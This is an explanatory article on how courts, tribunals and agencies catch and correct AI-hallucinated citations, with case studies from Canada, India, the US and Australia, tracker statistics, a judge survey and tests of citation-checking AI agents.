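An appeal court could uphold the result and still order the invented passages struck out, with almost no disadvantage to the winner. The California court in *Campos* corrected the record in its own published opinion, but the family court's order, which contains the invented law, still governs who keeps the dog.

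### Rulings that appeals do not reach

The Mississippi fabrications reached a higher court partly by chance. If Wingate had refused the preliminary injunction in August 2025, the state would have had nothing to appeal. The restraining order would have lapsed, and the Fifth Circuit would probably never have examined it. Smith also wrote that his court was "lucky" that the state had attached the original order to a later motion. Appeal courts work from the record, so a faulty order missing from it is difficult to review.

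Most rulings never get that far. An appeal may cost more than the case is worth, or the deadline may pass before anyone checks the citations. A settlement also prevents an appeal. A company that loses an early motion because of invented authority may settle rather than pay for years of litigation, and the ruling will have affected the settlement amount. CorMedix could have faced that choice if its lawyers had not caught the errors in Neals's opinion.

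When a party does appeal, the court mostly considers the arguments in the briefs, so a losing party that notices a fabrication late may have forfeited the chance to raise it. Appeal courts can also affirm without writing an opinion, which leaves errors in the lower court's ruling uncorrected and gives later readers no warning.

Errors are even harder to correct in arbitration, where the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute and courts enforce the award much like a judgment. Under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can cancel an award for fraud or corruption, evident bias, serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that the Act's grounds are exclusive. A mistake of law is not among them, so if an arbitrator sincerely relies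 on an invented case, the loser probably cannot get the award cancelled for that reason.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a petition filed in a federal court in California in April 2025, LaPaglia tried to get around this. LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam video game store, and alleged that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. The evidence was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT for another piece of writing, was about to go on a trip, issued a 29-page award about two weeks after the last briefs, and included facts that were untrue or absent from the record. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, which is weak evidence because chatbots are unreliable at detecting AI-written text.

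LaPaglia's legal theory is stronger than the evidence for it. LaPaglia argued that the parties had agreed to a human arbitrator, so an arbitrator who lets a machine decide has exceeded the powers they granted. This argument avoids the rule against reviewing mistakes because it concerns who decided, not whether the decision was right. The Esquel judges had a similar concern, but they annulled a conviction because they could not tell how much the chatbot had done, while the losing party in an arbitration has to meet a much higher burden and show that the arbitrator let a machine decide.

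Showing this would usually require the arbitrator's drafts or testimony, and courts rarely let a losing party question an arbitrator about how they decided. Arbitrators also don't have to give reasons unless the parties' agreement or the arbitration rules require them. An award that is just a single figure has no citations to check, so a party who suspected that a chatbot had produced it would have almost no evidence to show a court.

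## Court review and audits of agency decisions

Courts examine an agency's reasoning, though they rarely examine an arbitrator's. The losing party normally appeals within the agency first, where the appeal body can often reconsider both the facts and the law and replace a bad decision with its own. A court reviews the decision later and mainly checks whether the agency's stated reasons are sound.

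A court that rejects an agency's reasons usually sends the case back, because the legislature gave the decision to the agency, not to judges. In *INS v. Orlando Ventura* (2002), the US Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had settled an asylum question itself before the agency had considered it. A person who shows that an agency relied on an invented authority therefore tends to get a new decision from the same agency, and the outcome may be the same.

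### A phantom ruling in a refugee case

Dezso Horvath, a former police officer from Hungary, received refugee status in Canada in 2016. Six years later, Canada's border agency learned of a Hungarian arrest warrant against him for harassing a former partner. The government asked the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, to cancel his status, and the tribunal did so in December 2024. The tribunal member found that Horvath had hidden the offence and would not have qualified if he had declared it, because the Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed a serious non-political crime (Fleury, 2026, *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR*). Horvath replied that he had not known about the charge and that his old police force had invented it in retaliation (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*).

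The case depended on whether harassment is serious enough to count. The member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it is. The member did not name the ruling, and Judge Angus Grant of the Federal Court found no such statement in his court's decisions. When the point came up at the hearing, the government's lawyer admitted having noticed the error too but attributed it to a typo. Grant credited the lawyer for the admission but rejected the explanation.

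Grant wrote that he would have overlooked a missing reference to a real ruling or an accurate paraphrase of settled law. But this was a direct quotation from a "phantom" decision, and it appeared to answer the deciding question. He found it "completely unclear" how the quotation originated and could not tell what part it had played in the member's thinking. On 3 November 2026, 23 months after Horvath lost his status, Grant sent the case to a different member.

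Grant also criticised the member for ignoring the sentence Horvath had reportedly received in Hungary, 180 hours of community service, and he weighed the errors together. So the ruling does not quite establish that a phantom quotation is enough by itself to make a decision unreasonable, although he did conclude that it made this one unreasonable.

Nobody established that AI was involved. Mach reports that the subject never came up in the proceedings, and Horvath's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that AI was used. Ivanyi thinks the member carelessly misread some of the large volume of case law that the government had supplied. His opinion carries some weight, since an allegation of AI use could only have helped his client. The tribunal's parent body, the Immigration and Refugee Board, directs members not to use AI in deciding cases, but this is weaker evidence because a New Jersey judge's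 intern used ChatGPT despite a similar ban.

The missing explanation did not prevent a correction. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Vavilov* (2019), a person challenging an agency's decision must show a flaw central enough to make the decision unreasonable. Horvath could show such a flaw from the text of the decision, without prompts, drafts or testimony. Grant also counted his uncertainty about the quotation's role against the decision. In a US court, Horvath would normally have had to argue that the error affected the result.

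A court that can decide a case without knowing what caused an error has little reason to find out. A lawyer who files an invented case often has to explain on oath where it came from, but the member did not have to explain anything to Grant. If a chatbot did supply the quotation, the member's other decisions may contain others like it, and sending back one case does not correct them.

*Federal Court criticizes refugee division's finding that Ethiopian lawyer's letter is fraudulent* (Carolino, 2026) describes a case in which the same tribunal dismissed a lawyer's letter as a forgery because of its grammatical errors, although the lawyer was not writing in a first language. The Federal Court sent that case back to a different member too, using an ordinary remedy for both mistakes rather than a special rule.

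### Claimants who have fewer chances to object

Horvath went straight to court because Canadian law allows no internal appeal against the cancellation of refugee status. Most people whose refugee claims fail have had more protection. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, describes the full process, in which an independent tribunal hears the claimant, an appeal body can reconsider a refusal, and the claimant can stay in Canada until the process ends.

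In March 2026 a new law, Bill C-12, closed this route to people who claim asylum more than a year after first entering Canada. An immigration officer now assesses the risk they face, typically on paper. They have no guaranteed hearing and no appeal on the merits, and going to court does not automatically stop their removal. A claimant could therefore be removed before a court rules that the officer relied on a nonexistent case.

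Rehaag used AI tools, with human checks, to analyse nearly 29,000 published Canadian refugee decisions from 2006 to 2025. About one claimant in nine had claimed late. Among the late claims, refusals involving gender or sexual orientation were more likely than other refusals to be overturned on appeal or in court. Late claims on other grounds did somewhat worse on review than timely ones. The study covers only published decisions and is not about AI errors, but it suggests that, for at least one group, the government has removed the stages at which mistakes were found.

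### The tax tribunal that recalled its own order

India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal hears taxpayers' appeals against the tax department. In the Buckeye Trust case, the tribunal withdrew a faulty order on its own initiative, before any court had reviewed it.

In 2018 the businessman Anand Nadathur put partnership interests and shares worth 6.69 billion rupees (nearly $80 million at late 2024 rates) into a family trust, which declared no income. A tax officer accepted the declaration in a single paragraph. A senior official set that assessment aside in March 2024 because the gift was exempt from tax only if the trust existed solely to benefit relatives, and the trust deed let the trustees add anyone as a beneficiary. The trust appealed.

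On 30 December 2024 the tribunal ruled against the taxpayer, in an order by Prakash Chand Yadav, one of two members on the bench. The order made the partnership interests taxable by treating them as "shares" and reading "and" in the statute as "or". Singh (2025), in *Did Hallucinating AI Mess With a Tax Tribunal Order?*, reported that the order cited three judgments of the Supreme Court of India and one of the Madras High Court that do not exist.

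Eight days later the tribunal recalled the whole order and set a new hearing. The text of the recall, reproduced in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, gives "certain inadvertent errors" as the only reason, with no mention of AI or missing judgments. The tax portal TaxTMI lists the four cases and presents them as the cause of the recall, which is very likely right but is an inference. The tribunal did not disclose who had noticed the problem.

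The trust then learned that the member said to have written the order wanted to rehear the case. It asked the tribunal's president for another bench and petitioned the Karnataka High Court. Nagaprasanna halted the case on 19 August 2025, after the trust's lawyer argued that a rehearing before the same member would look biased. In that interim order, which he quotes in *Buckeye Trust vs Registrar* (Nagaprasanna, 2025), he wrote that the recalled ruling appeared "prima facie" to be AI-driven and that the recall bore this out. The second point goes too far, since a tribunal can recall an order for many kinds of error. He made no final finding about AI, because the president moved the case to a different bench and the petition became unnecessary.

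The new bench also dismissed the trust's appeal, on 12 February 2026, but its decision in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2* (Dubey, 2026) is narrower than the first. The bench upheld the senior official because the tax officer had not made the necessary enquiries, and it left the trust free to argue its case when the department assesses it again. The decision does not repeat the reading of partnership interests as shares. Dubey did write that the trust was not solely for relatives, which seems inconsistent with his statement two pages later that the bench was not commenting on the merits.

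The same New Jersey judge withdrew the CorMedix opinion and reissued it with the same outcome. In Bangalore, two different members reached the second result, so it is better evidence that the appeal would have failed without the invented cases. The trust still gained from the rehearing, because the second decision did not include the holding that its assets were taxable as shares. A court that asked only whether the appeal should fail would have found the errors harmless and might have left that holding in place.

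The recall took eight days, but the trust waited another 13 months for a new decision and spent part of that time arguing about who should hear the case. A fuller recall order might have shortened that argument. Dubey criticised the tax officer's one-paragraph assessment on the ground that "reasoning is the heart of an order", but his own account of the case's history omits the recalled order.

### Invented studies behind a grant policy

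*Hennepin County v. HHS* concerns policy-making rather than the adjudication of an individual claim, but in both kinds of case US courts ask whether the agency acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way.

Since 2010 Congress has funded local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for new grants on very different terms. Grantees would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", an understanding of how the body works when healthy. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, freeing the money for the new ones. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education nonprofit sued.

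The notices cited published research in support of body literacy. Kate Talmor, in a sworn declaration for the plaintiffs, reported that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three resembled articles published in different journals. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, which it called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The link to AI is an inference from this pattern, and the court made no finding that HHS had used AI.

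HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reports that HHS did not answer a request for comment from The Washington Post. The newspaper had earlier checked a White House report on children's health that the HHS secretary led. At least 21 of the report's 522 footnotes had dead links, and several of the studies it cited did not exist.

The false references take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and the policy would probably have failed even if all seven of its footnotes had been genuine. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found more serious faults in the policy. HHS had forbidden grantees to "normalize" teenage sex without defining the term. Most of the money had to go to programmes that copied ones already proven to work, yet HHS acknowledged that standards for body literacy barely existed. It had also dropped its earlier approach without explaining why.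 At the hearing the government's lawyers offered a milder reading of the new terms, but the judge refused to consider it because a court reviews the reasons the agency gave at the time.

Invented studies may still be a worse defect in a policy than invented cases in a ruling. Judges can find the correct law themselves, but they defer to an agency on scientific questions because the agency is supposed to have weighed the evidence. If the evidence doesn't exist, there is no expert judgment to defer to. The District Court did not need to go that far.

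On 19 August, 57 days after the notices came out, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. The judge declined to restore the cancelled grants because power over them may belong only to the Court of Federal Claims. King County, Washington, had warned that it would run out of money for a three-year study within two months, and the Planned Parenthood affiliate had begun laying off staff. According to Georgetown Law's case tracker, the two sides were still arguing in mid-September over whether HHS must hold the money back. The tracker lists no final ruling.

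The injunction had one advantage over the order in *Horvath*, because it blocked the new conditions for every applicant, including those that had not checked any footnotes.

### MiDAS

An agency can also apply one faulty method in thousands of separate decisions. There may then be no public notice for a court to block, and each person receives a letter that seems to concern only them. Two systems from the 2010s show how long correction can take. Both applied fixed rules to government records and did not use generative AI.

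Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported and flagged differences as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the file. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

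The agency stopped issuing purely automated findings in 2015, after claimants had sued. It then reviewed a first batch of 22,427 automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. In a fuller count in 2017, it found error rates of about 85% in some 40,000 computer-only findings and 44% in some 22,600 cases in which an employee had taken part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but still left it far too high for an accusation of fraud.

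Michigan's unemployment agency had falsely accused more than 40,000 people. Most were cleared by the mass review rather than by their own appeals, and a federal lawsuit had pushed the agency to carry out that review. The state refunded about $21 million, but compensation for the harm took much longer. Claimants filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. The state argued first that they had sued too late and then that it could not owe damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. A $20 million settlement won final approval in 2024, more than ten years after the system started.

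### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a simpler mistake on a larger scale when it looked for overpaid benefits. From 2015, and nationally from 2016, it divided the tax office's figure for a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight.

The scheme that became known as Robodebt calculated debts by averaging a person's yearly income across every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and to owe the agency money. To escape the debt, people had to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

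Some people appealed their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. Each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not change its method or appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding judgment. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court nothing to decide.

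A second test case succeeded in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato. It also stopped relying on averaging alone, and the next year it promised refunds. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. He put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Its findings led to a further claim, which the government agreed in September 2025 to settle for A$475 million.

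Carney had identified the fault in 2017, but everyone else got the same answer only after a court case that the government could not avoid, followed by a class action and a public inquiry.

### What individual appeals miss

An appeal can correct an agency's decision only if the person harmed knows something is wrong, thinks it is worth contesting and meets the deadline. Many people assume a government computer has the right figures, and a debt of a few hundred dollars rarely justifies hiring a lawyer.

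The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. The Immigration and Refugee Board's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026) reports 59,800 decisions on refugee claims between April and December 2025, and a Federal Court overturn rate for asylum decisions below 1%. The low rate doesn't show that over 99% of the decisions were sound, because claimants who win have no reason to go to court and those who lose need the court's permission to be heard. If one decision in a thousand contained a phantom quotation like the one in *Horvath*, there would be about 60 in those nine months, and perhaps a handful would reach a judge.

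Generative AI would make some of this harder. Robodebt used one formula, so one ruling against averaging was enough to identify every unlawful debt based on it. Hallucinations differ from one decision to the next. A tribunal member might cite an invented case on harassment one day and misquote a real one on identity documents the next, and a judgment about the first would not help anyone find the second. Claimants might also struggle to bring a class action, which depends on questions that all the members share. Their best common question would probably be whether the agency let staff use a chatbot without checking its output.

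Hallucinated cases are easier to audit in another respect. Michigan had to reopen tens of thousands of files to learn who had committed fraud, but an auditor can find nonexistent cases by checking each citation against a legal database, without hearing from the claimant. Rehaag's analysis of almost 29,000 decisions shows that one researcher with AI tools can now review a tribunal's published decisions in bulk. This kind of search would miss real cases that a decision misdescribes, and invented facts, which an auditor could catch only by checking the claimant's file. It also requires agencies to publish their decisions or at least open them to an auditor.

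Recent audits of automated decisions have mostly looked at conventional software. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. The law had changed to require officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the automated process continued without that step. A person who appealed on the facts might never have discovered that officials had skipped it.

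The government agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the same benefits system. After the review was published in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from the Federal Court's decision in Amato's case. Deloitte issued a corrected version that October and disclosed in it that a generative AI model had been used, but did not say that the model had caused the errors. It also repaid part of its fee.

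## Counts of cases and surveys of judges

Audits of decisions for invented citations are rare, so most of what we know about the number of AI errors in law comes from people who collect court decisions. The largest collection is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data researcher, started in April 2025 because there was little data on the subject. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database is a good record of who gets caught, but it is a poor measure of how often judges make these errors.

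### What the tracker counts

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses proven or alleged AI use in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools, and coverage is best for the US, where court records are easier to get. One decision may deal with several bad filings, and one lawyer can account for several entries. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found five lawyers with more than one case among the US entries, including a family lawyer with four cases in 30 days.

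Some entries in the tracker may not involve AI. Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer over 19 invented judgments, but the lawyer blamed a database, and the court treated AI as only one possible cause. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the tracker's records on 12 October and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Of these, 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified".

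The tracker also misses many errors. Charlotin leaves out fake citations that no court linked to AI, and cannot collect errors that no court discussed. The tracker does include subtle errors, though. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in the autumn of 2026 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support, although some of those matters may include invented cases too.

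### Whether the number is falling

Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The decline may be partly an illusion, because Charlotin finds many decisions months after judges write them. In late December 2025 the tracker held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it held 2,203, including 939 from before 2026. Charlotin had therefore added more than 220 older decisions after the year ended, which raised the earlier total by almost a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will rise from 376 to nearly 500, more than in any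 quarter so far. The count could also fall because judges stop writing about an error that has become routine, even if advocates keep making it.

The rise before 2026 is much clearer. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives the tracker's US totals as 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. Charlotin began searching only in 2025, so some of that growth must reflect more searching, but this is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold increase in one year.

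In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published another count, of more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They combined cases they had tracked themselves with Charlotin's data, so the two totals overlap and neither independently confirms the other. They conclude that the number of such filings is growing steadily, but their graph shows a running total, which can never go down. Their collection is still useful as a catalogue because it sorts errors from real filings into types, from nonexistent cases to wrong page references.

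### Who made the errors

Langham's breakdown of the US entries, taken from the tracker on 27 July 2026, separates judges from everyone else.

| Who used AI, according to the tracker | 2025 | 2026 to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Litigants without a lawyer | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |
| All US entries | 524 | 668 |

One entry from 2026 does not appear under any heading. By October the US total had reached 1,492. Vaquill counted 885 entries for litigants without a lawyer, 587 for lawyers and about 20 for others, including judges and experts.

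Litigants without lawyers also account for most of the British cases collected by Matthew Lee, a barrister, whose count reached 100 in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files. Litigants without lawyers may also face closer checking, since an opponent with a legal database can look up every case.

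The same caution applies to Pfefferkorn's finding that 90% of the law firms in 114 US cases were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up much of the profession.

Judges account for eight entries in 19 months, less than 1% of the total. That figure is uncertain because Charlotin includes, as an exception, some judicial decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. An entry can also name more than one source of the errors. For *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge. Vaquill counted every entry that mentions a lawyer as a lawyer's, so its count for judges leaves out cases like this one.

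Some counts exclude judges' errors by design. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious cases in a party's submissions, so a ruling that itself cited a fictitious case would not qualify. Canada may have at least one such ruling. National Magazine recounts a March 2026 press report about a Quebec Superior Court decision that appears to cite invented cases, though nobody has established whether AI was responsible.

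### What federal judges report about their own AI use

A survey can reach judges whose errors nobody has noticed. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a short questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 of the 1,738 active US bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They randomly chose about 29% of each group. Linna believes it is the first study of AI use to rely on a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern (2026), which led the study.

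Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3%) replied. A third of the bankruptcy judges answered, but only six appeals judges did, too few to support any conclusion about appeals courts. Judges who like AI may have been more eager to reply, or judges who use it may have been reluctant to admit it, and the researchers could not tell which effect was larger. Even without such bias, the main results have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way because the sample is so small.

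The survey mainly asked judges how often they used 12 AI tools in their judicial work, including ChatGPT and the AI research tools from Westlaw and Lexis. About 62% of the judges had used at least one, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Judges used tools made for lawyers more often than general chatbots, which should reduce but not eliminate the risk of invented cases.

Judges next ticked the tasks for which they used AI. The most common was legal research, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. Two of the 110 judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The same share used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% used it to "inform" them. If the sample is representative, some 520 federal judges were using AI for legal research by the end of 2025, and about 30 were drafting with it. An invented case can reach an order through research alone,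 as the CorMedix opinion showed.

Judges' answers changed with the wording of the question. About half ticked "I don't use AI in my work", yet 15 of them had just reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly. They may not have thought of a research assistant inside Westlaw as AI, or may have used it too little to mention.

The answers about staff are probably even less reliable. Nearly 40% of judges said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, while 45% said their staff did not use it at all. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to exaggerate it, and two respondents wrote that they did not know. Before the CorMedix errors came to light, Neals would presumably have answered that nobody in his chambers used AI, because the intern had hidden it. Another judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for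 a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the memo were fake.

A third of judges permitted staff in their chambers to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. These categories overlap somewhat, because several of the judges who reported a ban still allowed some uses, such as research in Westlaw. Only 38.9% recalled the court administration offering any AI training.

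The questions about AI use did not cover whether false content had reached a draft or a signed order, so the survey gives no error rate. It also leaves out state judges, who signed all four of the party-drafted orders in Georgia and California, and the officials who decide asylum and benefit claims. Judges' use of AI has probably grown in the year since they answered.

### Why a low count does not show a low error rate

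The number of errors in a tracker depends on four quantities multiplied together:

recorded errors = documents × share containing an error × chance that someone reports the error × chance that a court then writes about it

Eight recorded errors could mean that judges rarely rely on hallucinations, that hardly anyone reports such errors, or that courts fix them without saying what went wrong, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

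The last quantity is probably small for rulings. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief has good reason to write about it, since the order explains the penalty, but a judge who withdraws a ruling has little reason to explain why. Neals, Wingate and the Indian tax tribunal in the Buckeye Trust case all corrected their rulings without mentioning AI, so none of these corrections would meet Charlotin's main test.

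A low count can also have innocent causes. Judges issue far fewer documents than advocates file, they seldom draft with AI if the survey is right, and their clerks often check citations before a ruling goes out.

### The chance that someone reports an error

Suppose several people read a document and each of them might report an invented case in it. The error survives only if every one of them lets it through. If the readers act independently, the chance of that is the product of their separate chances of letting it through. So:

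chance of detection = 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

Here m₁ is the first reader's chance of missing the error or staying silent about it, m₂ is the second reader's, and so on for n readers.

The probabilities in the following table are **invented** to show how the formula works. They are not estimates.

| Document | Reader | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting, once noticed | Chance the error gets past this reader |
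|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Opponent | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Filing | Judge or clerk | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Order | Losing party | 60% | 25% | 85% |

The chance that both readers miss the error in the filing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of detection is 80%. Only one reader has a motive to check the order, and the chance of detection there is 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

In this example, the losing party is as good at spotting an invented case as the opponent who reads the filing. But an opponent who reports an error gains an advantage with almost no effort or risk. The losing party has to tell the judge about the judge's own mistake, perhaps while that judge still has to decide the rest of the case, or pay for an appeal that may fail because the error was harmless. The 25% is an invented figure for the share of losing parties who would raise the error anyway. If the losing party had no lawyer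 and only a 10% chance of noticing the error, the chance that they would notice and raise it would drop to 2.5%.

If 80 percent of errors in filings were reported but only 15 percent of errors in orders, a tracker would show over five times as many errors in filings, even if advocates and judges had made the same number.

Differences in detection alone probably can't explain the gap between advocates and judges. Langham's figures for 2025 and 2026 contain 1,177 entries for advocates and eight for judges, or 147 to one. If both groups had made the same number of errors, and people had reported 80% of the advocates' errors, they would have reported only about one in 180 of the judges'. That reporting rate seems too low even for rulings, so judges very likely make fewer of these errors than advocates. How many fewer is unknown, and the error rate per AI-assisted order could still be worrying.

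The formula also assumes that readers catch errors independently of one another, which is doubtful for filings. Judges often look up a case because the opponent has questioned it, and a subtle misdescription may fool both. At the extreme, if the judge catches only errors that the opponent has already caught, detection falls from 80% to 60%. An additional reader matters more for orders because they have so few readers. A checker who read every order and caught half the errors would raise detection in the example from 15% to about 58%.

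### Data that could replace the invented numbers

The most direct evidence would come from an audit of random samples of filings and orders from the same courts and months, with every citation and quotation checked against its source. Researchers could then read the case files to see whether anyone had reported the errors. This would estimate the share of documents with a fabricated citation and the chance of detection, though it could not always establish whether AI was responsible.

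An audit would have to rely on sampling. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* puts the number of civil cases pending in federal courts in 2025 at 633,000. Checking each document is also getting slower, because newer models cite more cases per document, and the cases are more obscure. Liu and colleagues found that half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one later model was 105.

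When two readers check the same filings separately, statisticians can estimate how many errors both missed, using the method by which ecologists count fish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that opponents find 60 errors, judges find 50, and 30 are on both lists. Judges caught half of the errors that opponents found, so they probably caught about half of all errors. The estimated total is therefore 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. For this method to work on court filings, sanction orders would have to record who found each error and whether the judge had already been alerted to it. If opponents and judges tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low.

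For rulings, the hardest number to obtain is the chance that a losing party raises an error. A confidential survey could ask lawyers how often they had found a false authority in an order, and whether they then wrote to the judge, appealed or did nothing. Courts could supply the rest of the data by logging every ruling they withdraw or amend because of a false citation, including those a judge noticed unprompted. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which told Grassley that it did not systematically track these cases, would be the obvious body to keep such a log for federal judges. The chance that a reader notices an error is easier to measure, because researchers can plant false citations in documents and count how many the readers catch.

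## Experiments on catching AI errors

Researchers have planted errors in legal text and counted how many a machine catches. Others have given law students AI advice that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they rejected it. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on judges or clerks reading a draft ruling, so it is unknown how often they would catch an invented case before the ruling is issued.

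### How many errors there are to catch

Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of false citations rose from 1.23% to 6.57%, a change very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the Princeton CITP summary of the research limits the conclusion to free and low-cost models, so the strongest paid models may well be improving.

These rates are per citation, and most legal documents have several. If every citation had the same independent chance of being false, 12% of documents with ten citations would contain at least one false citation at the lower rate, and 49% would at the higher rate. Errors probably cluster in a few documents, which would make the true shares smaller.

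The 17% to 33% error rate that the Ninth Circuit cited for commercial legal research tools comes from an older, preregistered study, meaning its researchers published their plan before collecting data. The rate is a share of questions, not of citations, so it isn't directly comparable to the ChatGPT figures. Such errors still reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

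### Machines that check citations

Liu and colleagues also built a test for software that looks for false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what real cases decided, 258 of which were wrong. They then tested AI agents, models that can run a series of searches before answering, on 390 of the 1,300 items.

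The agent using GPT-5 flagged 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running the model Opus 4.8, flagged only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Newer versions of both models now exist and may do better.

| Planted error | How the researchers made it | Share the GPT-5 agent caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, reporter or page to an implausible one | Over 80% |
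| Wrong case name | Paired one real case's name with another's reference | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page within the right case | 52.8% |
| False quotation | Swapped one or two words for synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misdescribed case | Changed what the case decided, or used a model's wrong summary | 83.2% |

The figure for misdescribed cases may overstate the agent's skill. Most of the 300 model-written statements were wrong, so an agent that distrusted all of them would have scored well on that part of the test.

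False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real court than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were false. If only ten in every 1,000 were false, and Claude Code's rates of catches and false alarms stayed the same, it would flag about 70 citations, of which only six would be real errors. This estimate is rough because the test scored flagged passages, not whole citations.

CourtListener, the free database that the agents searched, returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two thirds. A clerk with Westlaw could find most of these cases in seconds and clear the false alarms, but a litigant without a subscription might not be able to tell a missing record from an invented case.

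The excerpts were also much easier to check than a full document. Half of them had two citations or fewer, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000. Even so, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and running out of steps explains more than a third of the misses the researchers examined.

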